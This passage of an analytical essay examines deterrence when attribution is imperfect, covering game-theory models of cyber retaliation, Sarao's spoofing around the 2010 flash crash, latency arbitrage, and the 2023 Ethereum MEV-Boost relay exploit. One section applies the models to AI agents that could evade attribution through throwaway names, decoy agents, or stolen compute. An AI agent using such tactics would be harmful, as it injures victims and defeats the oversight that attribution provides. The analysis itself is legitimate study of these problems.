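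Before the improvement, only a Saudi attack can produce signal 2, so Iran responds to that signal by retaliating against Saudi Arabia. After signal 1, Iran believes with probability 16/21, or 76 percent, that Israel attacked, and retaliates against Israel. Israel is therefore punished for an attack of its own with probability 2/3, and Saudi Arabia with probability 1/3. Both countries attack only when the gain is 1, so Israel uses 4/5 of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 1/2.

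Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. Even if nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that produces signal 2 would now have only a 38 percent chance of being Saudi and a 62 percent chance of being Israeli. Neither probability is high enough, so Iran stops retaliating after signal 2, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that produce signal 1 are then Saudi, and Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible drops from 76 to 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating after signal 1 as well, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. Both attack probabilities have risen to 1, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

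The example depends on a narrow margin, since Iran was 76 percent sure that Israel was the culprit and needed to be more than 75 percent sure to retaliate. It proves that better detection can undo deterrence, but not that this happens often.

In the second counterexample, the evidence becomes more precise. The only attacker, say North Korea, always has an opportunity to attack and gains 1/3 from doing so. The defender, the United States, has a y of 1/2, so it is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked. Traffic from North Korean servers appears after three quarters of attacks and one quarter of the time when there is no attack.

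If North Korea always attacked, the United States would retaliate every time it saw the traffic, and the added risk of punishment would outweigh North Korea's gain. If North Korea never attacked, the traffic would always be a false alarm and the United States would ignore it, so North Korea would gain by attacking. So in equilibrium both choose at random. North Korea attacks with probability 1/4, which makes the traffic 50 percent likely to come from an attack. The United States retaliates against 2/3 of such traffic. An attack then raises North Korea's risk of punishment by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3, which equals its gain from attacking.

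Now the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. The snippet appears in a quarter of all attacks, and those attacks previously looked like ordinary suspicious traffic. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet. But an extra 1/4 chance of punishment does not outweigh North Korea's gain of 1/3, so the United States still has to retaliate some of the time when it sees only the traffic. That traffic is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. At the old attack rate, the United States would be only 40 percent sure that North Korea had attacked. North Korea has to attack more often, with probability 1/3, before the United States is willing to retaliate when it sees only the traffic. The United States then retaliates in those cases 1/3 of the time.

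In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga explains that better identification makes a defender retaliate more after some signals and less after others, and that average retaliation can fall. In this example, the chance that an attacker is punished falls from 1/2 to 5/12. The one benefit is that the chance of punishment without an attack halves, from 1/6 to 1/12, but the defender is still worse off whenever its loss from an attack exceeds 1/2.

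The United States could restore the old equilibrium by treating traffic the same with or without the snippet. But North Korea knows that once the United States sees the snippet is missing, it has a reason to hold back.

### Weaker and stronger means of retaliation

In an extension of the model, the defender can choose among weapons that differ in the damage they do, how much the defender gains by using them on the guilty, and how much the defender loses by using them on the innocent. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a weapon at least as destructive as the existing ones never increases attacks, but adding a weaker one can.

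Suppose the defender has only a severe response, which does damage of 1, brings a benefit of 0.5 and causes the defender a loss of 1 if the target is innocent. The defender uses this response whenever it is more than 50 percent sure of the target's guilt. If it then acquires a mild response, with damage of 0.2, a benefit of 0.45 and a loss of 0.5 if the target is innocent, it will use the severe response only when it is more than 90 percent sure. When it is 70 percent sure, for example, the damage it imposes falls from 1 to 0.2. But when it is between 10 and 50 percent sure, it now uses the mild response, where previously it did nothing. Whether deterrence weakens overall depends on how often each level of certainty occurs.

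A more destructive weapon cannot have this drawback, because it can only make the defender's response more damaging. Baliga and colleagues take this as some support for the spirit of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. But they acknowledge that the model omits the consequences of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. The model also has no second round in which the target strikes back. These omissions make the result a poor argument for severe weapons, because escalation is the main worry with such weapons.

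### Whom a false flag imitates

An attacker can also deliberately create misleading evidence. Baliga and colleagues study whom it would imitate by letting one attacker mimic any of the others. (If several could mimic, they might all end up imitating almost any one party because the rest were already doing so.) Other things being equal, the mimic prefers to imitate a party that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy.

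A mimic would obviously choose to imitate a party that is aggressive or easy to copy. More surprisingly, it also prefers one that is easily identified. Such a party's own attacks reliably leave evidence that points to it, so when that evidence appears, the defender is more confident that the party is guilty and suspects the mimic less. But the more often the mimic uses the same disguise, the more the defender will suspect a forgery, so the mimic may have to spread its attacks over several disguises.

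Baliga and colleagues cite Russian hackers who used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. They also mention GhostNet, a spying operation that researchers traced to China in 2009, though they could not rule out that another state was working through Chinese computers. A reputation for aggression has a partial advantage, because it attracts imitators whose existence lets the aggressive party plausibly deny its own attacks.

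### Committing in advance

So far the defender has chosen its response only after an attack, too late to prevent that attack. Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that can commit to a response beforehand, for example through a military doctrine that commanders face penalties for ignoring. They prove that no attacker attacks more often when the defender can commit than when it can't, and that the defender retaliates against each attacker at least as much after at least one kind of evidence. The defender should not necessarily retaliate more after every kind.

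Their example has one attacker, which gets an opportunity to attack half of the time. An attack gains it either 1/4 or 1, with equal probability. Strong evidence appears after 1/2 of attacks and 1/6 of the time when there is no attack. Ambiguous evidence appears 1/3 of the time, whether or not there is an attack. The defender is equally likely to be eager (y = 3/5) or reluctant (y = 1/5).

Without commitment, the attacker takes every opportunity. Strong evidence then makes the defender 75 percent sure of the culprit, and ambiguous evidence makes it 50 percent sure. An eager defender needs to be only 40 percent sure, so it retaliates after either kind of evidence, while a reluctant one needs to be 80 percent sure and never retaliates. An attack therefore raises the risk of punishment by (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6, which is below even the smaller gain.

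With commitment, the defender's best policy is to retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. An attack now raises the risk of retaliation by 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which is just enough to deter the attacker when its gain is small, so it takes only half of its opportunities. (The paper gives the fall as from 1 to 1/4, but the 1/4 also counts the times when there was no opportunity.) The policy requires a reluctant defender to retaliate half the time after strong evidence, although it would rather not. Ignoring ambiguous evidence doesn't weaken deterrence, because an attack doesn't make that evidence any more likely. Now that attacks are rarer, such evidence also leaves even an eager defender only 25 percent sure.

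More generally, a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should favour retaliating after the most informative signals. This counts against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's 2010 proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. An attack's apparent country of origin is weak evidence of who is responsible, as Solar Sunrise showed, and it becomes weaker when deterrence succeeds, because false alarms then make up a larger share of all alarms.

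A defender that commits to a retaliation policy should also concentrate on the attackers it can influence, who may not be the most aggressive. In the example, no policy would stop the attacker when its gain is 1. Extra threats help most against attackers who are nearly indifferent about attacking and whose attacks leave distinctive evidence. Baliga and colleagues use this to question the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China.

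### Claims about the capacity to retaliate

So far, the attackers have known how much retaliation would hurt. States in cyber conflict often keep this secret, because revealing a cyber weapon lets opponents fix the flaw it exploits. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines whether a defender can still deter an attacker with unverifiable claims about its capacity to retaliate. That capacity is either high or low, and the defender can freely claim either. There is one attacker, and the defender has imperfect evidence of whether it attacked.

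In equilibrium, the defender cannot always tell the truth, because if the attacker believed every claim, a defender of one type would gain by posing as the other. But an equilibrium can exist in which a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes makes the same claim.

In one numerical example from *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, the probability of an attack is 0.772 when the defender's claims carry no information and 0.715 when they carry some. The decrease comes from admissions of weakness. By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks with probability 0.41 after an admission of weakness and 0.87 after a claim of strength. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever evidence it sees, so the attacker gains little by abstaining. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only when the evidence points to an attack,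 so the attacker can usually avoid punishment by abstaining.

In another example, informative claims raise the probability of an attack from 0.260 to 0.729, yet the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The loss falls because the defender retaliates by mistake less often and because more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to respond well. But the gain is tiny given that attacks become nearly three times as likely. The gain also depends on correct retaliation making up for 90 percent of the damage when the defender is strong and 70 percent when it is weak. That might be realistic for a victim that can seize back stolen money, but not for one whose files have been copied.

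Complete deterrence is impossible in this model. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as false and never retaliate, so the attacker would gain by attacking. NSI's *Cyber Deterrence*, a summary of a talk by Welburn, reports that he considers denial the ideal approach for the United States, though he thinks signalling and deception could improve deterrence.

A defender that pays to send a signal may still need to commit to a signalling scheme in advance. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) includes a case in which the defender can burn money to show how much it values what it is defending. Some of the schemes work only if the defender can commit to them, because a defender with less at stake would otherwise gain by sending a different signal.

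### Applying the model to software agents

Baliga and colleagues had mainly states in mind, so applying their results to software agents is an inference. The model assumes a fixed list of suspects, each of which suffers when the defender retaliates against it. Agents with disposable names fit neither assumption. If a punished thief loses only a throwaway name worth less than the loot, its x is above 1, and retaliation cannot deter it, however good the evidence.

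Throwaway names may also weaken deterrence against agents that have a lot to lose. In the earlier illustration, suspect A could stand for the crowd of disposable names, and B for an established agent with a valuable reputation. Retaliation cannot deter the crowd, so its attack rate stays high. Much of the suspicion then falls on the crowd, so B is less likely to be blamed if it raids. B can also raid under a new name, which diverts blame as a false flag does, but without framing a specific agent.

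If the defender suspected every new name, it would have to estimate how often each newcomer raids from the average for all newcomers, because it has no history for any one of them. Honest newcomers would then face punishment whatever they did, so they would have less reason to stay honest. It would be better to list operators as the suspects, since they have more to lose, if the evidence could link a raid to an operator.

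The model also assumes that at most one attacker has an opportunity to attack at a time. Baliga and colleagues say that it still applies to simultaneous attacks if their costs and benefits add up and the evidence about each attack is independent. Agents that work together are likely to violate both conditions. A theft might need ten agents and bring in nothing if one is missing. The evidence about each agent may also be correlated, since copies of the same program tend to leave similar traces. Suppose the evidence shows that one of ten identical agents is guilty, but not which one. If they belong to ten operators, the defender is only 10 percent sure about each and will probably do nothing. If all ten belong to the same operator, the defender knows which operator to punish.

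A group could also deliberately create the cover that arises as a side effect in the model. One expendable agent could raid conspicuously and repeatedly while the others raid quietly and leave similar evidence. Separate attackers have no reason to do this, because the conspicuous one would be punished while the others benefited. But a single operator controlling all the agents would get the benefit and might lose only the decoy.

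The model treats victims and raiders as separate players, but an AI agent may be both. Baliga and colleagues sketch what could happen in that case. Suppose B attacks A, and A wrongly retaliates against C. C may strike back at A if it can tell who hit it, and the conflict spreads. If C cannot tell, it may do nothing, so poor attribution could contain the conflict.

Finally, the model assumes that the victim benefits from punishing the right party. Governments may benefit through their reputation or public approval, but a small business whose agent has lost some money may gain almost nothing. If its y is 0.05, it has to be more than 95 percent sure before it retaliates, and it will rarely be that sure about a name it has never seen. A program that retaliated automatically would not need this benefit as a motive, but it would still have to choose a target on the same evidence.

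## Stock exchanges: the 2010 flash crash and races measured in microseconds

Programs do much of the trading on stock and futures exchanges, and the fastest react within millionths of a second. Traders usually cannot see each other's names, but the exchange has a record of who holds each account. Exchanges therefore show how speed affects deterrence when throwaway names are not the problem. Even so, prosecutors took almost five years to bring a charge in the best-known case of fraud by a trading program.

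### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within minutes, then regained most of it almost as quickly. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was then worth about $50,000. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares respectively, published the official reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the reconstruction's timeline and analyzes the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week.

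At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy trading could therefore speed up the selling, even if few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly but hold little for long, bought some of these contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues identified sixteen such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even combined with the slower middlemen, they held fewer than 6,000, or 8 percent of the fund's order. The high-frequency traders reacted to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before. The market could fail without them panicking because they had never been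 willing to hold more than a fraction of what the fund was selling. Shortly before the low, as prices kept falling, they also sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought.

By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. CME's executive chairman told Congress that the price then dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second, on sales of just 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. By then the price had fallen 7.7 percent within the hour, from 1,143.75 to 1,056. It rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where the drop had started.

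Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. The stock exchanges later cancelled such trades, which they could do because they knew both parties to each one.

### Sarao's orders

Navinder Sarao traded the E-mini from his bedroom in his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. He made part of his money by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Spoofing works because an exchange displays how many contracts are on offer at each price, and many traders take a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall.

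The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes Sarao's main method. A program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best current offer, where they were visible but unlikely to trade. Together they covered about 2,000 contracts on average, with a face value of nearly $129 million. When the market price moved, the program moved the orders with it, typically within half a second. Other traders saw the apparent supply and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy contracts for less. Only 90 of 19,888 such orders traded even in part. While the program ran, usually for about seven minutes, the E-mini's price fell by slightly more than one step of 0.25 points on average.

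The price moves were small, but Sarao traded tens of thousands of contracts on most days. The order puts his gains from spoofing at about $12.9 million. The victims were traders who bought or sold at prices they would otherwise have refused, and each probably lost too little to investigate. In February 2009, Sarao asked a programmer for a way to vary the size of his orders, because people would notice if he kept using the same size.

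CME already knew him from other trading. In March 2009 it contacted him about orders he was entering and cancelling before the market opened. Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015) reports that in March 2010 he told CME officials he was only showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. By coincidence, CME wrote to him again about the pre-opening orders on the day of the crash. Business Insider's *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash' supposedly bragged about* reports that he later told his broker he had phoned the exchange with a rude answer. Five days after the crash, Duffy told Congress that CME staff had reviewed trading by the most active firms, in a period with more than 3 million system messages, and had found no anomalies.

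So the long delay was in recognising that a fraud had taken place. Once investigators knew what to look for, they could easily identify the culprit. Records of completed trades were little help, because spoofing consists of placing orders that don't trade. Kirilenko and colleagues had the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash, but their data left out orders that nobody accepted.

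| Event | Date | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| CME reports no anomalies | 11 May 2010 | 5 |
| Criminal complaint | 11 February 2015 | 1,742 |
| Arrest in Britain | 21 April 2015 | 1,811 |
| Guilty plea | 9 November 2016 | 2,379 |
| Sentence | 28 January 2020 | 3,554 |

Sarao was charged four years and nine months after the crash, in a complaint sworn by an FBI agent (LaBerta, 2015, *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*). He had kept manipulating the market in the meantime. In his plea he admitted to doing so from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. If he discounted future losses by 5 percent a month, the illustrative rate used earlier, a penalty 57 months away would have counted for about a twentieth of its size.

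The civil settlement required him to give up the $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount, for a total of $38.6 million, and it banned him from trading for life. Leaving aside prison and the ban, having to pay three times the gain would deter a trader who thought the chance of paying was above one in three. But the authorities had frozen only about $7 million, in the account the court ordered him to hand over first. If they could never have collected more than that, he would have kept part of his gain even if he had been certain to be fined. The threat of prison made up for some of this, since the original charges carried a maximum of 380 years.

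The judge gave him a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Prosecutors had asked for leniency, citing his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and his extraordinary cooperation. He had taught investigators how to recognise spoofing in the record of orders, and the government changed its detection software as a result. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that more than a dozen people had since faced spoofing charges. The light sentence may therefore have strengthened deterrence overall by making future spoofers more likely to be caught.

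### Whether Sarao helped cause the crash

The government's case rests on the state of the order book. On 6 May Sarao ran his layering program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, unusually long for him. Its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. By 2:40 they covered 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the visible buy orders. He placed another 135 large sell orders between 1:33 and 2:45 and cancelled nearly all of them. In the settlement he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which regulators had already linked to the crash.

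There are good reasons to doubt that Sarao contributed much to the crash. When the regulators published their report in 2010, CFTC commissioner Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a growing shortage of buyers and the fund's sale. Sarao's layered orders disappeared more than five minutes before the E-mini reached its low. Only 81 contracts from these orders traded all day, whereas the fund had sold 35,000 by 2:45. He had used the same methods the day before, with 2,500 contracts in layered orders and about 25,000 in other orders, and the market did not crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

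The small number of completed trades is the weakest of these objections, because spoof orders affect prices without being executed. Two hours of apparent selling could have discouraged buyers before the fund started selling. But the comparison with the previous day suggests that his orders were not enough to cause a crash, and nobody has shown that they were necessary. He made his admission to settle the case without a trial, and it is much better evidence of what he did than of how the market would have behaved without him.

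The settlement avoided the problem by basing the payments on his profits instead of the losses in the crash, so the amount was much easier to prove. But a penalty calculated this way might not be enough to deter an operator whose agent causes far more damage than the operator gains.

### Races to take an outdated price

Latency arbitrage is a legal way to profit from speed, in which a fast trader accepts an outdated offer before its owner can withdraw it. Suppose a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell, is offering 100 shares at $10.01. A move in the futures market then raises the shares' value to $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while four rivals send orders to buy at the old price. If all five are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-five chance of being first. It loses $9 if it fails, so its average loss is $7.20. To cover such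 losses, it must widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive.

Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern in the E-mini that fits this account. On the days before the crash, when high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. But a price rise after a purchase doesn't prove that the seller had tried to cancel. Researchers also need the messages sent by the traders who lost a race to observe it.

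Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained those messages from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. These included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they could identify when several firms pursued the same price at almost the same moment. For a typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, they found about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which time light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms had more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

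A typical race was worth only about half a price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage is worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They also estimated that eliminating it would reduce the trading costs investors pay to market makers by 17 percent. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on the London exchange, so it is less certain than the findings about that exchange.

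None of this is theft, because the market maker offered to trade with anyone at the posted price and the faster trader accepted. Nobody has broken a rule, so threatening retaliation would be inappropriate, and even a perfect record of who won each race would not change the outcome. Trading bots on blockchains compete in similar races, often under untraceable names.

### Trading halts

The five-second pause on 6 May worked without anyone knowing who was selling or why. Traders sometimes leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and in a thin market each such sale can trigger the next. CME's safeguard paused trading when these sales would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 points. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. An auction then set the new opening price. A false alarm would have stopped trading for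 five seconds, whereas mistaken retaliation can do lasting harm to an innocent party.

Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery. The timing supports him, although he was defending his own exchange. He also testified to renewed buying just before the pause, so some recovery might have followed anyway. The pause covered only the futures contract, and many shares kept falling for several minutes. Duffy complained that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. A halt gives much less protection if sellers can trade elsewhere.

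The circuit breakers that stop all share trading did not trigger that day because, at that hour, they required a 20 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which had fallen by just under 10 percent. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. Falls of 7 and 13 percent now each stop trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Individual shares have their own price limits, based on their average price over the previous five minutes. The market-wide rules halted trading four times in March 2020, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

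Trading halts don't stop latency arbitrage, because the price moves that start a race are far too small to trigger a halt. They wouldn't have stopped Sarao on an ordinary day either, when his program moved the price by a step or so.

### Batch auctions

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so arriving a microsecond earlier can be decisive. As a remedy, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them all together at a single price.

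In the earlier example, suppose the share's value jumps to $10.10 with 60 milliseconds left before the next auction. The market maker has plenty of time to cancel its offer at $10.01, even if its rivals are 10 microseconds faster. Their speed matters only when the jump comes so late that they can respond before the auction and the market maker can't. That window lasts 10 of the 100,000 microseconds between auctions, so about one jump in 10,000 falls within it.

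Even then the market maker would lose less, because its rivals would have to compete on price. Suppose three of them bid $10.07, $10.08 and $10.09 for the same 100 shares. The auction price has to be at least $10.08, since at any lower price at least two bidders would each want all the shares. The market maker sells for at least $10.08 instead of $10.01 and loses at most $2 instead of $9.

The remedy makes everyone wait briefly, which hardly matters to a person investing for years. Exchanges have less reason to like it, because they sell fast connections and data to the firms that race. The remedy also depends on a central operator that can make every trader wait for the same deadline. Two software agents that deal directly with each other have no such operator unless they agree to use one.

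### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the flash crash. Records of share trading were spread across many exchanges and brokers, and in 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records each order for American shares and listed options from when a broker receives it through every change, transfer and cancellation, along with a code for the customer. Investigators can therefore connect orders that one customer has spread across several brokers, even when each broker would see only a part that looks harmless.

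This is an attribution system, and it also helps with detection because it includes cancelled orders. But it leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded Sarao's trading in the E-mini. Even for shares, somebody has to recognise a suspicious pattern among billions of records.

Critics objected that the government would hold a record of every investor's trades. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, but kept the codes. Investigators can still follow one customer's orders through the database, but they have to ask a broker for the name.

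Its funding has also been in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the cost, finding that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers. The ruling left the database in place but reopened the question of who should pay for it.

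## The twelve-second theft from Ethereum trading bots

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of digital money on which anyone can trade without opening an account. The ledger shows every trade and the address that made it, but no exchange or broker holds a list of the people behind the addresses. In April 2023 somebody exploited a software flaw to take about $25 million from trading bots in about 12 seconds. Thirteen months later American prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. Nobody at their trial disputed that they had taken the money, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. A judge nevertheless acquitted them in November 2026 because prosecutors had not shown that taking it was fraud.

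### How a sandwich trade works

Before a trade on Ethereum takes effect, it waits with other pending transactions in a public queue called the mempool. Every 12 seconds the network randomly picks a validator to propose the next block, a batch of transactions in a fixed order. Each validator deposits 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) for the right to take part. Whoever controls the order of transactions in a block can profit from it. Philip Daian and colleagues analysed such profits in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2020) and named them miner extractable value, after the miners who then did the validators' job. The usual name is now maximal extractable value, or MEV.

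One way to extract it is the sandwich trade, in which a bot spots a pending purchase, buys just before it and sells just after. Many Ethereum traders trade with a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price by how much it has of each. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so every purchase makes the next one more expensive. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a trader sends an order to buy $10,000 worth of tokens. Without interference, the trader would receive 9,091 tokens, but a bot spends $10,000 on tokens first.

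| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | |
| Bot buys | 110,000 | 90,909 | Bot pays $10,000 for 9,091 tokens |
| Trader buys | 120,000 | 83,333 | Trader pays $10,000 for 7,576 tokens |
| Bot sells | 108,197 | 92,424 | Bot receives $11,803 |

The bot makes $1,803 before fees, and the trader ends up with a sixth fewer tokens. Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept, which limits how far a bot can push the price.

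Unlike latency arbitrage, which exploits a price that has gone out of date, a sandwich trade creates the bad price that the victim pays.

Now suppose the trader is willing to spend the $10,000 at any price. The bot can put $900,000 into the same pool, buy 90,000 of its tokens, let the trader's order go through and then sell everything back. It gains about $9,900, nearly all of the trader's money. But it gets its $900,000 back only if the transactions run in the planned order. If someone else already owns 90,000 tokens and sells them right after the bot's purchase, that person collects the $900,000, and the bot is left with tokens that would sell for about $47,000.

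### What happened in April 2023

If a bot announced its sandwich in the mempool, other bots could exploit it, so bots send their trades through private channels. According to the indictment, 90 percent of validators used an optional program called MEV-Boost, which had been running for seven months. Bots send bundles of transactions to a builder, who assembles a block and passes it to a relay. The relay shows the validator only the payment on offer and the block's header, which is a short summary. It releases the block's contents once the validator has signed the header. By then it should be too late to change the block, because a validator that signs a second block for the same turn incurs a penalty.

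Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a defence brief, summarises the indictment's account, which the brothers accepted only for the sake of argument. On 2 April 2023 they sent eight transactions as lures. Bots built sandwiches around them, spending about $25 million on tokens that the indictment calls particularly illiquid (the defence denied that they were). The relay offered one of the brothers' validators a block containing the bots' trades.

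The validator returned a signed header with two important fields set to zero, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026). This made the block invalid, but the relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then assembled a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the lures with sales of the same tokens, which the brothers already held. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains that the network added their block to the ledger because it had rejected the first one.

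It is less clear why the bots' own safeguards failed. The indictment says their bundles were coded so that the purchases would not go ahead unless the lures came next. The defence replied that, if so, the purchases should have been impossible. CryptoNewz's *How MIT Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) says the brothers picked three bots that lacked certain checks.

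The theft happened too fast for anyone to interrupt, but it was easy to see afterwards because the ledger is public. On 3 April Mudit Gupta, a security researcher, posted that a "rogue validator" was exploiting MEV bots and had already taken more than $25 million, and he explained how the attack worked. Developers later fixed the flaw.

### A certain penalty of $1,800

Ethereum automatically punishes some misconduct by validators by destroying part of their deposit, which is known as slashing. A validator can be slashed for signing two different blocks for the same turn, which could leave the network's computers with conflicting versions of the ledger. The two signatures are enough to prove the offense and identify the validator, so the network can take the penalty from its deposit even if nobody knows who owns the validator. An honest validator runs little risk, because it signs two blocks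 for the same turn only if its operator makes a mistake, such as running the same validator on two machines.

The network slashed the brothers' validator for proposing two conflicting blocks, according to *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* by Coin Center, a Washington group that advocates for cryptocurrency users. BTC-ECHO reports that the validator was also removed from the network. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* puts the penalty at 1 ether, then worth $1,800, which is about $1 for every $14,000 taken.

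Slashing therefore quickly punishes nearly all of the guilty and almost none of the innocent, and nobody has to identify the culprit. But the expected penalty was only $1,800, against a gain of $25 million. Even a harsher version of the rule could not have matched the gain, because the validator's whole deposit of 32 ether was worth about $58,000. CryptoNewz reports that the brothers had set up sixteen validators, and all sixteen deposits together were worth about $920,000, less than 4 percent of the gain.

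Deterring this raid would have required a deposit of about 14,000 ether. Few people could afford to deposit that much to become validators, and nearly all of the money would sit idle, because an ordinary block offers far less than $25 million to steal. Deposits for AI agents have the same problem if an agent can occasionally take far more than it usually handles. In this case, making the relay check two more fields was much cheaper.

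The slashing penalty was for breaking a rule that protects agreement about the ledger. The network imposed no penalty for swapping the lures or for keeping the bots' money.

### From an address to a name

The brothers had prepared for months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. They studied how the bots traded, set up shell companies, and used several private addresses and foreign exchanges. Afterwards they turned down requests to return the money. (A victim can write to a pseudonym without knowing who owns it, but has little to threaten it with.)

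About $3 million went to an address where foreign law enforcement later had it frozen. The Bit Times' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader* (2024) describes what happened to the remaining $22 million or so. The brothers allegedly exchanged it for Dai, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar), passed it through a lending protocol and changed it into another stablecoin, USDC. It then went to an exchange account belonging to Pine Needle Inc., a company the brothers had set up, and finally to a bank account connected with their business.

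The head of the tax investigators in New York said his unit "simply followed the money". Every transfer on Ethereum is public, so investigators could trace the stolen funds from address to address. Exchanges and banks normally check who their customers are, so the company's accounts are the most likely place for investigators to have connected an address to a name. The brothers could use pseudonyms on the ledger, but they needed institutions that check identities to turn the proceeds into dollars. An AI agent that steals computing time, or tokens it can spend directly, may never need such an institution.

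Prosecutors also relied on the brothers' internet searches about exchanges with weak identity checks, ways to conceal their part in the exploit, extradition, and the crimes they were later charged with. If the prosecutors' account is right, the brothers had thought about punishment and went ahead anyway. Based on the searches, they could have expected to escape detection or believed that a court would find no crime.

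### Mistrial and acquittal

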